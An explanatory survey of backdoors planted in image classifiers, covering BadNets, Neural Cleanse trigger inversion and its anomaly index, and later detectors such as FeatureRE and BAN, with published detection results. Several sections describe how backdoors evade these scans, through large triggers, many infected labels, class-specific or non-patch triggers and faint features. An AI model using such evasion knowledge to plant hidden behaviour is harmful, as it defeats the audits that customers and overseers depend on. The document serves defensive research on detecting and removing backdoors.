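# Planted backdoors as a test of how well faults in neural networks can be found and removed

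## What a planted backdoor is and what it lets a researcher measure

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. It leaves the network's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Security researchers first studied backdoors as a form of sabotage, since someone who trains a network for a customer, or puts one online for others to download, could hide a behaviour in it that users' tests would not reveal. Researchers now also plant backdoors in their own networks to measure how well a method finds or removes faults. They can measure this because they know that the fault is there and what it does. Accidental faults can't be used this way because nobody knows in advance what they are.

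### Networks, weights and training

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Between input and output lie layers of small computing units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers of its own, the weights, adds a further number, the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write the step for a whole layer *i* as

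aᵢ = φᵢ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ holds the activations of the layer before, wᵢ the weights, bᵢ the biases, and φᵢ is the fixed function. A common choice of φ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one as it is. On any given picture, then, some neurons have an output of zero. Liu and colleagues call these neurons dormant, and the ones that stay dormant on ordinary pictures become important once somebody goes looking for a backdoor.

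Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. A programmer supplies a training set of inputs with their correct labels, and a loss function that measures how far the network's predictions are from those labels. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Thousands of these steps, each usually computed on a small batch of examples, produce a trained network. This procedure finds good weights but almost never the best ones, because solving for the best ones exactly is too hard. As Liu and colleagues note, even an honest trainer may therefore return weights that differ from the optimum. This means an auditor has no correct set of weights to compare with a suspect set.

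Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a small dataset. It lets people adapt a network that somebody else has paid to train, and it is also one way a defender can try to remove a backdoor.

### A white square on a traffic sign

In *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on reconstructing triggers, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in a network trained on the German Traffic Sign Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of colour photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They stamped a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into the bottom right corner of about a tenth of the training images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, and changed the labels of the stamped images to one randomly chosen class, called the target label. They then trained the network as usual.

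Gradient descent fits false labels the same way it fits true ones. The loss falls both when the network classifies an unstamped sign correctly and when it gives a stamped sign the target label. These two goals rarely conflict, because Wang and colleagues chose a square that does not occur naturally in the pictures, so training finds weights that achieve both.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Here, the network put 97.40% of stamped test images into the target class. Clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that the network classifies correctly, was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a network that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way on unaltered data. The difference is about 40 images in a test set of 12,630, and a customer who receives only the backdoored network can't detect it because they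 have no clean network to compare it with.

Attack success and accuracy on clean inputs mean little separately. A network that gave the target label to every picture would score 100% on attack success and be useless as a classifier. A backdoor also does not have to work almost every time. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt three backdoors from earlier papers, the one in a face recogniser, triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses, succeeded on 100% of test images, while the one in a recogniser of spoken digits, triggered by a noise pattern, succeeded on 77%. Success rates from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues' third backdoor had no target label and sent a traffic sign with a sticker into any wrong class, so they defined its attack success as one minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it.

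A trigger can also be something already present in the input, rather than a stamp or a sound that someone adds. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the public description of a backdoor research programme funded by the US intelligence community, gives the example of a network that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing. A saboteur has trained it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA says a trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common one would disrupt the network's everyday work and make its users suspicious.

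### BadNets

The white square is based on *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, calls it the first backdoor poisoning attack, where "poisoning" means tampering with training data. The taxonomy adds that another group introduced triggers blended into the training data at about the same time. Gu and colleagues started from the fact that training a large network took weeks on many processors, so people relied on strangers, either outsourcing the work or downloading a finished network and fine-tuning it.

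The customer in their scenario fixes the network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers. A saboteur who could change the architecture could add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the answer, but the customer would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues asked whether the weights of an unmodified network could both detect the trigger and change the answer. They tried it first on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and trained a network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On digits with the pixel, every network gave the false label at least 99.91% of the time. On clean digits, the networks were at most 0.17 percentage points less accurate than one without a backdoor, and some were slightly more accurate. A customer's validation set, the labelled examples held back for testing,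 contains only clean images, so good results on it are no evidence that a backdoor is absent.

They next tested networks that sort US traffic signs into three broad classes. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. To check that this did not depend on digital editing, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the last experiment, they took a backdoored network trained on US signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network retrained from one without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2% respectively. The backdoor still had an effect after retraining on clean data, though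 a weaker one.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. It is easy to confuse with a backdoor because the effects are similar and because Wang and colleagues call any input with a trigger an "adversarial input". They still distinguish the two attacks in two ways. One trigger works on arbitrary images, whereas an adversarial alteration fits one image and fails on others. A backdoor also has to be put into the network before it can be used, while an adversarial attack works on an unmodified network.

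Gu and colleagues describe how other researchers had designed stickers that made a network with no backdoor misread a stop sign. The network's weaknesses determined what those stickers looked like. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the sticker, and can choose one that attracts no attention.

The second of the two grounds is firmer. Researchers had already found "universal" perturbations, single alterations that make an untouched network misclassify many different images, and Gu and Wang both cite them. So a pattern that works on many images doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor. A pattern is a backdoor only if somebody planted it, and an auditor who has only the finished network cannot observe how the pattern got there.

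### What the planter knows

If an auditor examines an ordinary network and reports no fault, nobody can tell whether the network is sound or the auditor missed something. But if a colleague planted a backdoor beforehand, the report is wrong. By repeating the exercise over many networks and leaving some without a backdoor, researchers can count both misses and false alarms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the IARPA programme, describes this on a large scale. The evaluators built 19,264 networks, put trojans into roughly half, and kept back test networks that the competing teams never saw.

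The ground truth is what the planter knows about the backdoor. (Machine-learning papers also use this phrase for the correct labels of training examples.) In the white-square example, the planter knows that the network contains a fault, that a white square in the corner triggers it, and that the effect is a particular wrong label. Measuring attack success rate requires all of this knowledge, because the researcher stamps the trigger on test images and counts how often the network gives that wrong label.

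Liu and colleagues experimented with pruning, which means switching off chosen neurons by fixing their output at zero. As they pruned more of the neurons that were dormant on clean images, the attack success rate stayed high for a long while and then dropped sharply. They could measure this drop because they had the trigger. They point out that a defender who doesn't know the backdoor cannot tell when the drop has happened, and has to decide when to stop pruning from clean accuracy alone.

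Even the person who plants a backdoor usually doesn't know where in the network it sits, because she chooses the images and labels but gradient descent sets the weights. Gu and colleagues had to search their own networks. In the first layer of the digit classifiers, they found filters (small grids of weights that the network applies across the whole picture) that responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, but they did find three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These were in the last convolutional layer (the last layer built from such filters). Researchers call neurons that contribute to the behaviour in this way backdoor neurons. Someone who plants a backdoor by editing weights directly at least knows which weights she changed.

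Two further gaps in the ground truth affect how far one can trust a score. First, the network may not have learned exactly the trigger that the planter intended. Wang and colleagues suggest that it can miss the precise shape and colour, so that a slightly different pattern sets off the backdoor more effectively than the original. Second, Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training can also leave trigger-like weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, so a false alarm on a network without a planted backdoor may reflect a real weakness.

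### Four tasks with separate scores

Papers on backdoors report success at four different tasks, and success at one says little about the rest.

A detection method classifies a network as clean or backdoored, and researchers score it on a mixed collection of both. A method can score well without identifying the trigger. For instance, the weight analysis that Reese and colleagues describe looks for statistical anomalies in the weights and never runs the network on an input.

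Reconstructing the trigger requires producing a pattern. A researcher can check whether this pattern sets off the backdoor and whether it looks like the planted trigger, and it may pass one check but fail the other.

Locating the responsible parts means identifying the neurons or weights that produce the behaviour. Whoever planted the backdoor seldom knows which ones these are, so researchers usually test the result indirectly, by switching off the identified neurons and checking whether the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy stays about the same.

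Removing the behaviour requires a low attack success rate and clean accuracy close to the original. A defender can attempt it without having done any of the other three. Liu and colleagues, for example, prune and fine-tune a network without testing whether it contains a backdoor. A low success rate on the planted trigger does not show whether some related pattern still works.

Researchers define backdoor detection differently. Wang and colleagues distinguish detecting, identifying and mitigating a backdoor, and count finding the target label as part of detection. Reese and colleagues divide the field into detection and mitigation, and treat trigger reconstruction as a detection method. A claim that a method "detects backdoors" may therefore mean only that it correctly told backdoored networks from clean ones, or that it also recovered something about the trigger.

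### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor who holds the weights can compute every activation, follow gradients back to the input, and alter the network to see what changes. An auditor with what Vassilev and colleagues call query access can only send inputs to the network and read its predictions. This auditor may find a trigger by chance while trying inputs, but cannot inspect or prune neurons.

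Clean data matters almost as much, because without correctly labelled samples the defender cannot measure clean accuracy, and so cannot tell whether a repair has ruined the network. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has such samples, the trained network and enough computing power to test and modify it. They do not assume access to the poisoned training set, where a search for oddly labelled images with white squares might quickly reveal the backdoor. The IARPA programme left out the training data because, as Reese and colleagues explain, organisations often take their networks from vendors or open repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained.

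Some auditors also have a reference model, an earlier or trusted version of the same network, and can compare it with the model they are auditing to see what has changed. A developer checking its own fine-tuning run has a reference model, but someone who has downloaded a single file of unknown origin generally doesn't.

An auditor who has a collection of other networks, some clean and some with known backdoors, can use them to train a detector. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller networks and where such collections were available. Outside a competition, the auditor would have to build the collection. For one method of this kind, that means training thousands of networks, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The auditor would also have to decide which backdoors to plant, and so guess what kind of fault she is looking for.

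## Reconstructing an image trigger by gradient descent

Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the suspect classifier and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. The auditor doesn't know the trigger or the target label, or whether there is a backdoor. For each label, she uses gradient descent to look for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to images of every other class. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, she concludes that it is the target label of a backdoor and takes the patch as a reconstruction of the trigger. This kind of search is called trigger inversion, and the patch it produces is called the reversed trigger.

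### Why a backdoor makes one label cheap to reach

In the traffic-sign network with the white-square trigger, changing 16 of an image's 1,024 pixels moves almost any sign into the target class. Nobody trained the network to respond this way for the other 42 labels. A patch that makes it classify both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign as a yield sign, for example, has to hide some of what tells them apart and add features of a yield sign, which normally takes more pixels. Wang and colleagues picture the classes as regions in a high-dimensional space, and the backdoor as a shortcut from every other region into the target's.

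They put this as an inequality. Let t be the target label, |T| the size of the planted trigger, and δ(i) the size of the smallest change that sends images of all classes to label i. Then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

The left half is nearly true by definition. If the planted trigger works on all images, the smallest pattern that does so can't be larger than the trigger. The right half assumes that the saboteur kept the trigger small so that nobody would notice it, and that it takes a large pattern to make the network give every image an ordinary label. Both assumptions are probably true, but neither has to be.

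### The stamping formula

The search needs a formula that can put any patch on any image:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the clean image and x′ the stamped one. The pattern Δ is an image the same size as x. The mask m has a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the pattern has 255 there. With m = 1 the stamped pixel is 255, with m = 0 it stays at 100, and with m = 0.2 it becomes 0.8·100 + 0.2·255 = 131. For the planted white square, Δ is white and m is 1 on sixteen pixels in the corner and 0 everywhere else.

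For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask has 1,024 numbers and the pattern has 3,072. The auditor looks for one set of these numbers that works on all the images.

Earlier attacks used masks of zeros and ones, so a mask with values in between may look like an unnecessary complication. Gradient descent needs it, because it changes numbers in small steps and a number that can only be 0 or 1 can't take one. A continuous mask lets a pixel fade in or out of the patch gradually. To keep the values within range, Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the file of the released code that runs the search, computes each of them from an unrestricted number θ, essentially as

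m = (tanh θ + 1) / 2

The value of tanh is always between −1 and 1, so m lies between 0 and 1 whatever θ is. The search adjusts θ, and the program treats the pattern's colours the same way.

### The objective

For a candidate label yₜ, the auditor solves

min over m, Δ of ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·|m|, for x in X

X is the set of clean images, and f(x′) is the network's prediction for a stamped one. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, here minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to yₜ. It is about 0.69 when that probability is one half and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so a low loss means that the patch works. The second term, |m|, is the sum of all the mask values (their L1 norm) and measures the size of the patch. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of pixels covered. For a continuous mask, 32 pixels covered at half strength count the same as 16 covered fully. The weight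 λ sets the penalty for a large patch relative to the penalty for one that fails.

The procedure is the same as for training a network, except that the auditor keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch on the images instead. She stamps a batch of images with the current patch, runs them through the network, computes the loss, and follows the gradient back through all the layers to the mask and the pattern. She then changes both slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues do this with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

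No single value of λ suits every label. If λ is zero, the patch can grow to cover the whole picture, and if λ is very large, the mask shrinks to nothing and the network labels the images as it would without the patch. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the patch still makes the network assign the candidate label to more than 99% of the clean images.

With its default settings, Wang's code starts λ at zero, so it first searches only for a patch that succeeds. Once the success rate has stayed at 99% or more for ten rounds in a row, λ takes a preset starting value and the patch begins to shrink. After every further ten successful rounds in a row, the program multiplies λ by 1.5. After ten rounds in a row below 99%, it divides λ by about 1.8. It keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%, and it stops early when λ has moved both up and down and twenty rounds have passed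 with hardly any improvement. If no mask reaches 99%, the program returns the last one it tried, so an auditor has to check the success rate before comparing mask sizes.

The size of the recovered patch is only an upper bound on δ, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the smallest patch. This matters most for the infected label, because if the search gets stuck and returns a needlessly large patch, the label looks ordinary and the auditor misses the backdoor.

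### From patch sizes to an anomaly index

A network with 43 labels yields 43 reversed triggers, and the auditor has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Its absolute size is little help, since images differ in resolution and some tasks have classes that are easier to confuse. Wang and colleagues compare each size with the median of all of them. They take the distance of every size from that median, and the median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a label with patch size s is

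index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues prefer the MAD because a few extreme values barely change it, whereas they would inflate an ordinary standard deviation, making them harder to detect. A label counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median, so unusually large patches are ignored.

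The released code comes with an infected traffic-sign network that makes a convenient example. The median patch size over its 43 labels is 64.47, about 6% of the image. The scaled deviation, 1.4826 times the MAD, is 13.24. Label 33 has a patch of size 16.12, which gives

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

This is well above 2. The cut-off in this network is 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38, and no other label has a patch that small.

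Wang and colleagues say that a label with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier. That figure assumes a normal distribution and applies to one label at a time. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a clean network with 1,283 labels would have about 29 flagged. The clean network of that size in their experiments had none. Patch sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution closely enough for the index to be read as a probability. It is safer to treat the index as a score with a cut-off that happened to work on the networks they tried.

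Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, developed a similar search in parallel and dealt with this problem directly. They look for a small change that moves images from one particular class to another, and they repeat this for every ordered pair of classes. With K classes there are K(K − 1) pairs. They take the reciprocal of each size, so that a suspiciously small change becomes a large number r, and fit a distribution G to the pairs that are least likely to involve a backdoor. Then they calculate how probable it is that the largest of all the reciprocals would be at least as large as the one observed if the network were clean:

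p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

The exponent corrects for the number of class pairs tested. Suppose a given clean pair has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding some value. With 43 classes there are 1,806 pairs, and the chance that at least one of them exceeds the value is 84%, so the value is no evidence of a backdoor. An auditor who reports a backdoor only when p is below 0.05 should in principle do so for 5% of clean networks, however many classes they have.

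Xiang and colleagues also correct for classes that the network already confuses. If it mistakes many images of one dog breed for another, a slight change will make it misclassify most of the rest, so the pair looks infected even when the two breeds are just hard to tell apart. They use the search to estimate how large a change would cause as much confusion as already exists, and add that to the measured size.

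Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the anomaly index is useless at the other extreme, when a network has only two classes. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the two sizes are. An auditor who followed the rule would pass every two-class network as clean.

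### Results on networks with known backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six networks with backdoors. They had planted four of the backdoors themselves, using the BadNets method, in networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST, 10 labels), German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 labels), and faces from two collections (PubFig, 65 people, and YouTube Face, 1,283 people). The trigger in each was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from a different research group and recognise the faces of 2,622 people. That group's method, the Trojan Attack, uses a trigger designed to strongly activate particular neurons. The trigger was a square in one network and a watermark of text and a symbol in the other, and both covered 7% of the image.

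All six infected networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had one below 2. In each infected network, the patch for the target label was much smaller than the patch for any other label. The result stayed the same when Wang and colleagues ran the search on half of the test images instead of the training data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. The sample was small, though, and because the two Trojan networks are identical before infection, it included only five different clean networks on which a false alarm could have occurred.

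The method was less exact about which label was infected. In YouTube Face it flagged the infected label along with 23 uninfected ones, and in Trojan Square along with one. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a serious problem, because the wrongly flagged labels really are easier to reach than the others, and repairing them as well lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants a safer network, but an auditor who has to report what a saboteur did would be wrong about 23 of the 24 labels flagged in YouTube Face. She could do better by ranking the labels by patch size, because the infected label still had the smallest patch.

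The search time grows with the number of labels. For YouTube Face, the search took 14.6 seconds per label on a single graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total. For larger networks such as the Trojan ones, a full search could take up to 17 days. Gradient descent finds a rough patch early and spends most of its time refining it, so Wang and colleagues stopped the search for all labels once the list of the 100 smallest patches had settled. They then completed it only for those 100 labels and for another 100 picked at random to estimate the median and the spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours. The infected label's index was 3.92, against 3.91 in the full search, and the number of wrongly flagged labels fell to nine.

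Qiu and colleagues ran the published code on other networks and got much worse results. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of four architectures, with between 19 and 152 layers, on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The triggers were simple patches covering 3.5% of the image, well within the size the method is supposed to handle, and all eight backdoors worked on more than 99% of stamped images. The index separated the clean version from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. In five pairs both versions scored below 2, so the method missed the backdoor, and in the other two both scored above 2, so it wrongly flagged the clean network.

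The gap between clean and backdoored versions tended to narrow as the networks got deeper. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks work with more abstract features, which makes the search harder. It is hard to say how much of the failure is due to depth, because they tested only one network of each kind and the search's success also depends on its settings. Detection also failed for the 19-layer network on traffic signs. An auditor who uses the six successes of the original experiments as a guide to another architecture is clearly relying on luck. Qiu and colleagues ran similar tests on two other detection methods and still judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three.

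### Comparing the reversed trigger with the planted one

Wang and colleagues had the planted triggers, so they could compare them with the ones the search reconstructed. The simplest test was whether a trigger set off the backdoor, and the reconstructed triggers did slightly better on it than the originals. They all succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, while the planted ones succeeded on more than 97.0%. This is unsurprising, because the search optimises for a high success rate and stops shrinking the patch when that rate falls.

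The table gives Wang and colleagues' measurements of the sizes of the planted and reversed masks, and of the overlap between the neurons that the two triggers activate. To calculate the overlap, they listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. A value of 1 would mean that the lists are identical.

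| Network | Planted mask | Reversed mask | Position | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | same | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | same | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | same | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | same | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | different | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | different | 0.117 |

In the four BadNets networks, the search put the patch in the bottom right corner, where the white square had been. The patch was a little smaller than the square in three of the networks and less than a third of its size in the PubFig network. In the networks that take colour images, many of the patch's pixels were not white. The patch differs from the square partly because the objective penalises every pixel that the backdoor doesn't need. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to the network learning the square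 inexactly.

In the Trojan networks, the reversed trigger looked nothing like the planted one and appeared somewhere else in the image. For Trojan Square, its mask size was 311, compared with 3,481 for the planted square. Yet it sent images to the same target label at least as reliably. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the Trojan Attack ties the trigger to a few chosen neurons but unavoidably affects others, so many different patterns set off the same behaviour. The search returns the smallest pattern it can find, which need not be the one the saboteur chose. They did not test this explanation separately, but the neuron overlap fits it. Both triggers strongly activated neurons connected with the backdoor, but the neurons that mattered most were largely different for each trigger. This is a problem for a defender who uses the reversed trigger to decide which neurons to prune.

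The search therefore finds a pattern that works, but it may not be the planted one. Xiang and colleagues likewise note that the small change their method looks for need not be unique. An auditor who doesn't have the planted pattern for comparison can measure only the success rate, and she learns little from that because the search optimised for it.

The search also finds patches with a high success rate for labels without any backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) includes an example from CIFAR-10 in which the reversed trigger for the class "airplane" looks like an airplane, though nobody had planted it. The search had produced a picture of the class, and the network classified images with that picture stamped on them as airplanes. *Pick your Poison* presents this as a failure of Neural Cleanse, which is a little harsh, since the method looks for a working patch for every label and uses only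 the patches' sizes to decide which labels are backdoored. But some classes have distinctive features that fit into a small area, and a patch showing one of them can be small enough to look like a trigger. Qiu and colleagues saw something similar in their deeper networks, where even the patch for the infected label tended to resemble the target class more than it resembled the planted trigger.

### Backdoors outside the method's assumptions

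Wang and colleagues also planted backdoors that they expected to cause trouble for the method, but some caused none. When they replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the index stayed above the cut-off in all four networks they tried. Using triangles and checkerboards as triggers made no difference for traffic-sign recognition.

Larger triggers were harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image, the reversed trigger grew too. Above 14 by 14, its size was no longer distinguishable from the sizes for uninfected labels, and the index fell below 2. The limit varied by dataset and was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels, because a network with more classes to tell apart needs a larger patch to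 reach an uninfected one, so a trigger can be larger before it blends in. They add that people are more likely to notice a large trigger, which is true of a white square, but they concede that there may be less conspicuous ways to make a trigger large.

A saboteur can also infect many labels, each with its own trigger. Every infected label adds another small patch to the list, which lowers the median and widens the typical distance from it, until no single patch stands out. On GTSRB, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor. The limit was 3 of 10 for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. Only the last step of the method fails, because the search still recovered a good likeness of the trigger for every infected label, and all of these patches were smaller than those for uninfected labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious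 defender could inspect the patches by eye. For traffic signs, she would see small squares in places where a sign has no reason to have one. This works as long as the triggers look artificial, but the defender loses the automatic decision that the index was meant to provide.

A different difficulty arises when several triggers share a target label, because the search returns only one patch per label. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network to give the same label in response to any of nine white squares, placed in the corners, along the edges and in the centre. A single run found one of the nine. They had to repair the network and search again, and after three rounds every trigger succeeded less than 5% of the time. From the first run, an auditor would correctly learn that the network has a backdoor and which label it targets, but not that eight more triggers exist. If she stopped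 after one repair, she would leave working backdoors behind.

In the last case, the left half of the inequality need not hold. A saboteur can train a trigger that works only on images of certain classes, for instance one that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs and leaves all other signs alone. Because the planted trigger no longer moves images of every class, there may be no small patch that does, and the target label may need as large a patch as any other. Wang and colleagues therefore search separately for each pair of source and target class, much as Xiang and colleagues do from the start. They tried this on one pair of handwritten digits and detected the backdoor. Searching every pair multiplies the search time by about the number of labels. If a search for one pair took as long as a search for one label, the 5.2 hours for YouTube Face would become about nine months. Wang and colleagues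 suggest that a divide-and-conquer search over groups of classes could reduce the factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but they left testing this to future work.

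## What trigger inversion assumes about the trigger

Neural Cleanse works when a backdoor meets five conditions. The trigger must be a small patch that looks the same on every image. The patch must consist of pixels, so that one can stamp it on a picture. It must work on images of every class. Gradient descent must be able to reach it from a random starting point. The backdoor must be active in the network during the scan. Researchers have since planted backdoors that violate each of these assumptions, and designed searches that drop one or more of them. The newer searches make other assumptions, and miss backdoors that violate those.

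### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that fit all images, so it can't represent the triggers of many later backdoors. A filter trigger changes the colours of the whole picture. WaNet warps the picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. The input-aware dynamic attack (IAD) generates a different pattern for each image.

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), an early alternative from 2019, starts from the neurons instead of the pixels. It takes a few clean images, sets neurons inside the network to various activation levels, and measures how the output changes. If a neuron has an abnormally strong effect, ABS searches for an input pattern that activates it and checks whether this pattern sets off a backdoor. ABS needs far fewer clean images than Neural Cleanse, but it assumes that each class has only one backdoor, as *Deep Learning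 Backdoors* (2020) points out.

FeatureRE, a method from 2022, looks for the trigger in the network's features, the activations of its last convolutional layer. It is based on an observation in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, who studied six kinds of planted backdoor. They picked out the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor and found that, for most images with the trigger, the combined activation of these neurons was nearly the same, whatever else the image showed. This makes sense, since a backdoor has to give the same answer for a frog and for a lorry. Geometrically, the features of images with the trigger lie close to a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of all possible features, on which a few coordinates are fixed and the rest are free.

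To find the slice, they cut the network in two. The first part turns a picture into features a, and the second part, B, turns features into a prediction. They then look for a mask m and a set of values t such that

B((1 − m)·a + m·t)

is the target label for all clean images. This is the stamping formula of Neural Cleanse applied to features. The difficulty is that a pixel has a natural range and a feature doesn't, so the search could return values that no picture would ever produce. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network at the same time, which alters pictures, and takes t from the average features of the altered pictures. There are three limits on the search. The altered picture has to stay close to the original, the chosen features have to be nearly constant across altered pictures, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. If overwriting these features produces the target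 label more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks for each kind of trigger, using ten clean images per class. A method that called every network clean would score 50%. FeatureRE classified 98% of the networks correctly when the trigger was a simple patch, 93% for filters, 93% for WaNet and 95% for IAD. ABS scored 95%, 83%, 78% and 58% for the same four triggers, in that order. K-arm, a method built on the Neural Cleanse objective, classified every network correctly for patches but missed all 20 filter backdoors.

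They also tried to defeat their own method, FeatureRE, by planting backdoors whose features did not separate from the ordinary ones. Its detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but the attacker lost performance too. The model's accuracy on clean inputs dropped from 94% to 87%, and the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 94%. They take these losses as evidence that a good backdoor has to have separate features, but they tested only one way of breaking that assumption, and another might cause smaller losses.

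### Backdoors with faint features

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared several inversion methods in *BAN* and found that the newer ones, which search the network's features, did worse than Neural Cleanse on simple patches. They proposed a method, also called BAN, that disturbs the neurons themselves.

BAN multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers that may differ between neurons. It chooses them by gradient ascent, making the loss on clean images as large as possible while keeping δ and ξ within a fixed limit. In a clean network, the resulting errors are spread across various labels. A backdoored network already has a shortcut to the target label, and activating it is the easiest way to cause errors, so the wrong answers are mostly that label.

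The effect varied between runs, so Xu and colleagues added a second step that separates the features the network needs for correct answers from the rest. It finds a mask m by solving

min over m of ℓ(m·a) − ℓ((1 − m)·a) + λ·|m|

where ℓ is the loss for the correct label when the last layer receives only the masked features. The first term favours a mask that keeps what the network needs to classify the image, and the second favours leaving out whatever misleads it. BAN then runs the disturbed network on the left-over features alone. If the predictions concentrate on one label, it reports a backdoor.

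The last term, λ·|m|, keeps the mask from filling up with ones, which would leave no features over to examine. BTI-DBF, the leading method at the time, used the same formula without this term. In Xu and colleagues' tests, BTI-DBF flagged 5 of 20 networks with a patch backdoor and none of the 20 whose trigger was a translucent image blended over the whole picture. With the term added, it flagged 18 of the patch networks and all 20 of the blended ones.

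The table adds up their results on CIFAR-10 over three architectures, with 20 networks of each kind per architecture. Unicorn, a method from 2023, extends the search to several other ways of representing an image. Bpp is a backdoor whose trigger subtly reduces the number of colour shades.

| Planted backdoor | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
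| None | 0 of 60 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended image | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Bpp | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse never flagged a clean network and caught nearly all the patches and blended images, even though a blended image covers the whole picture rather than a small part of it. It missed every IAD backdoor. FeatureRE found more than half of the IAD backdoors but missed 14 of the 60 simple patches and raised ten false alarms.

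Xu and colleagues explain the misses by how strongly a backdoor shows up in the features. They measured the network's loss on the left-over features alone, which was 0.26 for the patch and more than 2.2 for WaNet, IAD and Bpp. The elaborate triggers leave a strong, separate mark in the last layer, and the methods designed to detect them miss the fainter mark left by a white square.

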